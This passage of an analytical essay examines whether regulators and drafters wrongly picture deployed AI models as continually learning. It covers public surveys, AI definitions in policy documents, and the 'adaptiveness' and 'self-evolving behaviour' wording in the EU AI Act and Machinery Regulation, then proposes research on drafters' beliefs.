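Regular users did hardly any better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database. On another question, about how AI systems learn to write, 39% of people chose the right answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing.

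People may not hold these beliefs firmly. The four shares in the table add up to 100%, so anyone with no idea may have had to guess. The database answer is also partly right for products like the hospital's antibiotic assistant, which searches a document store before its model writes anything. None of the questions Mishra discusses asks whether a chatbot's weights change as people use it, so the results provide no evidence about how many people believe in software that rewrites itself.

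Interviews suggest that some people have no definite picture. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reports that interviewees in the United States and India lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work. They instead used words for what people do, such as "thinking" and "reading", a habit the FAA discourages in aviation.

The people who write assurance rules may not share the public's beliefs about machine learning. Some are legislators with no technical training, but many are specialists, such as the FAA experts who worked on AVSI's 2020 report.

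### How policy documents define AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) compared how AI researchers and policy documents define AI. They sorted definitions into those that compare a system with people and those that describe an ideal, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a stated goal. In a first survey, 18 of the 98 researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions described an ideal. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers preferred an example definition that described an ideal. The team then examined 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour.

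Krafft and colleagues warned that definitions of AI based on human abilities suit hypothetical future machines better than systems already in use, and could lead regulators to neglect existing systems. China's definition of autonomous weapons would have a similar effect, since it leaves out existing weapons with frozen models.

The samples were small, and the researchers surveyed had volunteered through mailing lists, although two further surveys with different recruitment gave similar results. No policymakers took part, which is a bigger limitation. The team used documents instead, because the people who write them are scattered and harder to reach than researchers. The documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, and offered guidance on AI ethics and policy rather than requirements for evidence of safety.

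The sorting also doesn't measure what people believe about weights. One of the team's examples of a human comparison, from the Alan Turing Institute, describes making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them, and that description fits a frozen model. Their example of ideal thought, from Google, is "computer programming that learns and adapts", which could easily suggest a program that never stops learning.

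### "Adaptiveness" in the EU's AI Act

Krafft and colleagues recommended that policymakers use the definition of AI that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted in 2019. It describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It mentions autonomy but not learning. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition, adding that AI systems vary in how much they adapt after deployment.

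The European Union used the same idea in its AI Act of 2024, which defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". If the Act had required adaptiveness instead of allowing for it, most medical AI would have fallen outside it, because manufacturers usually freeze their models before selling them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) remove most of the doubt. They describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may later give a different result. This is close to the FDA's idea of an adaptive algorithm. The Commission states that a system can count as AI without this capacity. It also divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase and accepts that a feature may be present in only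 one, so a model can learn while engineers build it and stop learning before anyone uses it.

The Commission is less clear in a later passage, where it says some systems fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". If adjusting output means changing weights, the passage requires something the Commission has just called optional. If it means only producing different outputs for different inputs, nearly all software does it. The Commission's examples suggest that it mainly meant to exclude simple methods, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The airfield classifier, with its three weights, might therefore fall outside the Act because it is too simple, but not because it is frozen.

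The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Still, the EU has a fairly good answer to whether its general AI law covers frozen models, but not to whether its machinery law does.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes weapons and machinery designed for the military, and most aircraft equipment comes under separate rules. It is still relevant here because its wording raises the question of frozen models unusually directly.

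A manufacturer can certify many machines itself, but the regulation lists six categories that an outside assessor, called a notified body, must examine. According to a European Parliament summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and another is machinery with such systems built in. The other four include vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools.

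Suppose a company sells a camera that stops a factory saw when a neural network recognises a hand near the blade. Engineers trained the network on pictures of hands and then froze it. If "self-evolving" covers any system that has learned from data, a notified body must examine the camera. If it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, the company may be able to certify the camera itself, provided it fully applies suitable standards.

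The regulation doesn't define the term. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a trained model should count even if its weights no longer change, because the risk comes from how a system acquired its behaviour. It points out that most deployed models are static. A narrower reading that covered only models that keep changing would therefore exempt most of the machine learning that factories use, including a frozen network that fails to recognise a hand in a dark glove.

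Intertek also argues that a frozen network has evolved behaviour because it can respond to patterns it has never seen. This is less convincing, since ordinary software does that too, as when a thermostat responds correctly to a temperature that nobody tested.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If all machine learning produced self-evolving behaviour, the drafters could have written just "using machine learning approaches". The regulation's general safety principles, which IBF Solutions quotes, also require manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's self-evolving behaviour or logic during its life, and the frozen saw camera has no intended evolution after sale. But the rule's purpose favours Intertek's reading, because outside assessment could catch dangerous errors in a frozen model as well as in one that keeps learning.

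Both sides of this dispute can have money at stake. A company that sells assessments gains customers from the wider reading, and a manufacturer of frozen components saves money under the narrow one.

In its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises that, when a machine has a built-in self-evolving system, the assessor examines only that system. The sheets don't explain how to tell whether a system is self-evolving.

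The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records that guidance on AI was still pending and that the guide would not be binding. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission planned to publish the guide in the last quarter of 2026. The first draft chapters, dated 18 October, cover cybersecurity, restraint systems, vibration and overhead power lines, but not AI.

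Some advisers present the doubtful picture as fact. In a November 2026 article, IBF Solutions, which sells product safety software and training, introduces AI as self-learning software that may change a product's functions after sale. It then describes the passage on self-evolving behaviour as the regulation's definition of AI. An engineer who relied on this article could reasonably conclude that a frozen model isn't AI, or that every AI model keeps changing.

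### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended both laws but kept the AI Act's definition of an AI system. It moved machinery to the part of the Act where most requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

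The meaning of "self-evolving" may still matter, even though the AI Act's definition clearly includes frozen models. The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk because of its role in machinery, and that classification depends partly on whether the product needs an outside assessment. For the saw camera, that may depend on whether the camera is self-evolving. Under the narrow reading, it could therefore be exempt from both the outside assessment and the new requirements, unless the company needed an outside assessment for some other reason.

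The amendment shows that its drafters knew of different kinds of machine learning. It adds a list of codes for the types of AI that assessment bodies may be qualified to examine. Most of the machine learning codes refer to the type of data, such as text or images, and a separate code covers systems that "learn from their environment". The list doesn't explain whether that means learning in service or reinforcement learning before release, so the older phrase is still unclear.

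### Attempts at correction

Experts have publicly objected to mistaken pictures of AI several times. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do and a superficial understanding of how robots learn and why they are unpredictable.

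The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The letter may have helped, but it also raised legal and ethical objections, so the outcome doesn't show that lawmakers changed their picture of how robots learn.

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) worked with the European Data Protection Supervisor on the leaflet about ten misunderstandings. AEPD rejects the belief that models improve by themselves. It also contrasts machine learning with expert systems and explains that no predetermined set of instructions defines a learned system's behaviour. It is careful not to suggest that all models stop learning, and notes that some, such as those that profile customers for marketing, could adapt to new data.

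The leaflet could correct one mistaken belief but give readers another, because it is too optimistic about explanations. It states that a well-designed model can produce decisions that all relevant stakeholders understand, but explanations did not reliably help doctors reject wrong advice in the experiments.

At a forum in Las Vegas, specialists from NASA and four companies discussed myths about certifying AI in aviation. Aerospace America reports that they rejected the claims that all AI is non-deterministic, that AI systems are unsafe and that certification would need a whole new set of assurance methods. They were right that not all AI is non-deterministic, although EUROCAE's page on its draft standard still describes AI systems that way.

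The claim about assurance methods is partly true, because EASA had to add learning assurance to the conventional process. Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the aircraft maker Joby, answered the claim about safety by saying that people declare systems safe based on "the ability to demonstrate processes". That describes how certification works, but it doesn't show that the processes suit machine learning. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace answered more usefully that the main danger is unintended behaviour, so developers need more validation data. The company speakers had an interest in persuading regulators that certification was achievable.

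A leaflet or a panel can change what a drafter believes, but somebody still has to change the wording of the rule, and the best time to do that is while a committee is drafting or revising it. After a legislature adopts a phrase such as "self-evolving behaviour", a non-binding guide can suggest how to read the phrase but cannot replace it.

### Other reasons for a flawed rule

A mistaken picture is only one possible cause of a poor requirement. Each of the others leaves different evidence:

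| Explanation | What it can explain | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Older technology | A rule that fitted the systems of its time | Examples and references from that period |
| Caution | A strict rule for systems that nobody can yet assess well | A stated worry that would apply however the system worked |
| Legal precedent | The same wording in successive documents | A drafting note that cites the earlier text |
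| Lobbying | Wording that helps particular organisations | A submission that proposes the words before they appear in a draft |
| Slow revision | An error that survives after experts notice it | A request for a correction, followed by a long delay |
| Mistaken picture | A requirement that makes sense only if the picture is true | The drafters' own predictions of what a system will do |

Older technology is a good explanation for IEC 61508's entry on AI and DO-178C's coverage rules, but it cannot explain the wording of the 2023 Machinery Regulation, because frozen neural networks were common well before then.

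Caution explains why the EU placed some machine learning on its strictest list, but not why it chose the word "self-evolving". The Commission can add a category to that list if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one of four further conditions, which include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty in existing methods of assessing the risks of new technologies. Both of these could apply to the frozen saw camera, and one of the concerns behind the regulation was that manufacturers might be unable to assess the risks of machine learning fully before sale. A cautious drafter who understood frozen models could therefore have wanted the same outside assessment, but would more likely have written "trained on data" than "self-evolving".

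Wording can persist because drafters copy precedent, as two senators did when they put the Pentagon's clauses on operating states into a bill. Copying is useful because lawyers already know how to interpret a familiar phrase and may argue that a new one must mean something different. But five documents with the same mistake may all repeat one person's error, so they shouldn't be counted as five independent pieces of evidence that drafters misunderstand machine learning.

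Suspicions of lobbying are hard to prove. The minutes of the April meeting mention many position papers that asked the EU to delay the machinery rules on cybersecurity. The Commission replied that it did not expect a delay. These papers show that organisations pressed the Commission about dates, but they don't show who suggested the term "self-evolving". Intertek's interest in the wider reading isn't evidence of lobbying either, because Intertek published its argument two years after the EU adopted the text.

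Slow revision is easier to document. The introductory text of the EU's machinery regulation cites a Commission report of February 2020 that found gaps in the existing product safety laws, including the machinery directive. The new rules will apply almost seven years after that report. By April 2026 the Commission and the standards bodies were also reviewing about 670 machinery standards against the new requirements. A committee with that much work may leave an awkward phrase alone even if every member understands the problem.

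These explanations can all be true of one rule. A drafter might hold a mistaken picture, a cautious colleague might approve the text for other reasons, and a later committee might copy it to save time. Mistaken pictures can also survive because they cause no obvious trouble, as with Kempton's householders. An assessor who examines the saw camera because they believe it keeps learning may still find that it misses dark gloves, and this useful result gives them no reason to question the belief.

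### Evidence from drafts and interviews

The most useful record would be a series of drafts with the comments that led to each change. If an early draft covered "machine learning" and a later one added "self-evolving" after somebody warned about systems that change after sale, the drafters probably intended the narrow reading. If "self-evolving" came from a list of synonyms for AI, the mistaken picture would be a better explanation. The public comments on the FDA's 2019 paper already allow a similar comparison, but only of what outsiders believed.

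Official minutes are usually too brief to show what drafters meant, but they sometimes do. At the April meeting, the machinery group discussed an unclear requirement about seat belts. The European Commission explained that it had intended its original proposal to make seat belts mandatory, without alternatives such as a padded interior. National representatives warned that courts would still follow the legal text. A similar statement about "self-evolving" would help historians a great deal, even if it didn't bind the courts.

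Interviews could test the drafters' pictures more directly. An interviewer could describe the airfield classifier, explain that it has just mistaken a gull for a drone, and ask what it will do with an identical gull tomorrow. This would be more useful than asking drafters whether they understand machine learning, because most would say yes. Someone who expects the classifier to have learned from the mistake either believes in software that rewrites itself or has assumed that this system learns online. Asking whether the weights are frozen would distinguish the two. The interviewer could then explain how the classifier works and ask the drafter to revise the clause. If the drafter left it unchanged, a mistaken picture would be a poor explanation for it.

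Interviews with committee members should take place soon after they draft a rule. Bill, who held the valve theory of thermostats in Kempton's study, soon forgot what he had worked out about his own thermostat, and a committee member may not remember a discussion from 2021. People may also describe their past reasoning as more sophisticated than it was, especially after public criticism.

An experiment would avoid relying on memory. Researchers could ask two groups of experienced drafters to write a testing rule for the same frozen model, after giving only one group a short, accurate explanation of how it works. If 60% of uninformed drafters and 30% of informed drafters would require tests for learning in service, a study with about 42 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would show whether an accurate explanation changes what people write,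 but not what happened in any particular committee.

It is unclear whether anyone has done such interviews or experiments with people who write assurance rules. Standards bodies could make this research much easier by publishing a short reason for each new requirement, stating whether the committee assumed that the system changes in service. A later committee could then check that assumption before copying the requirement.
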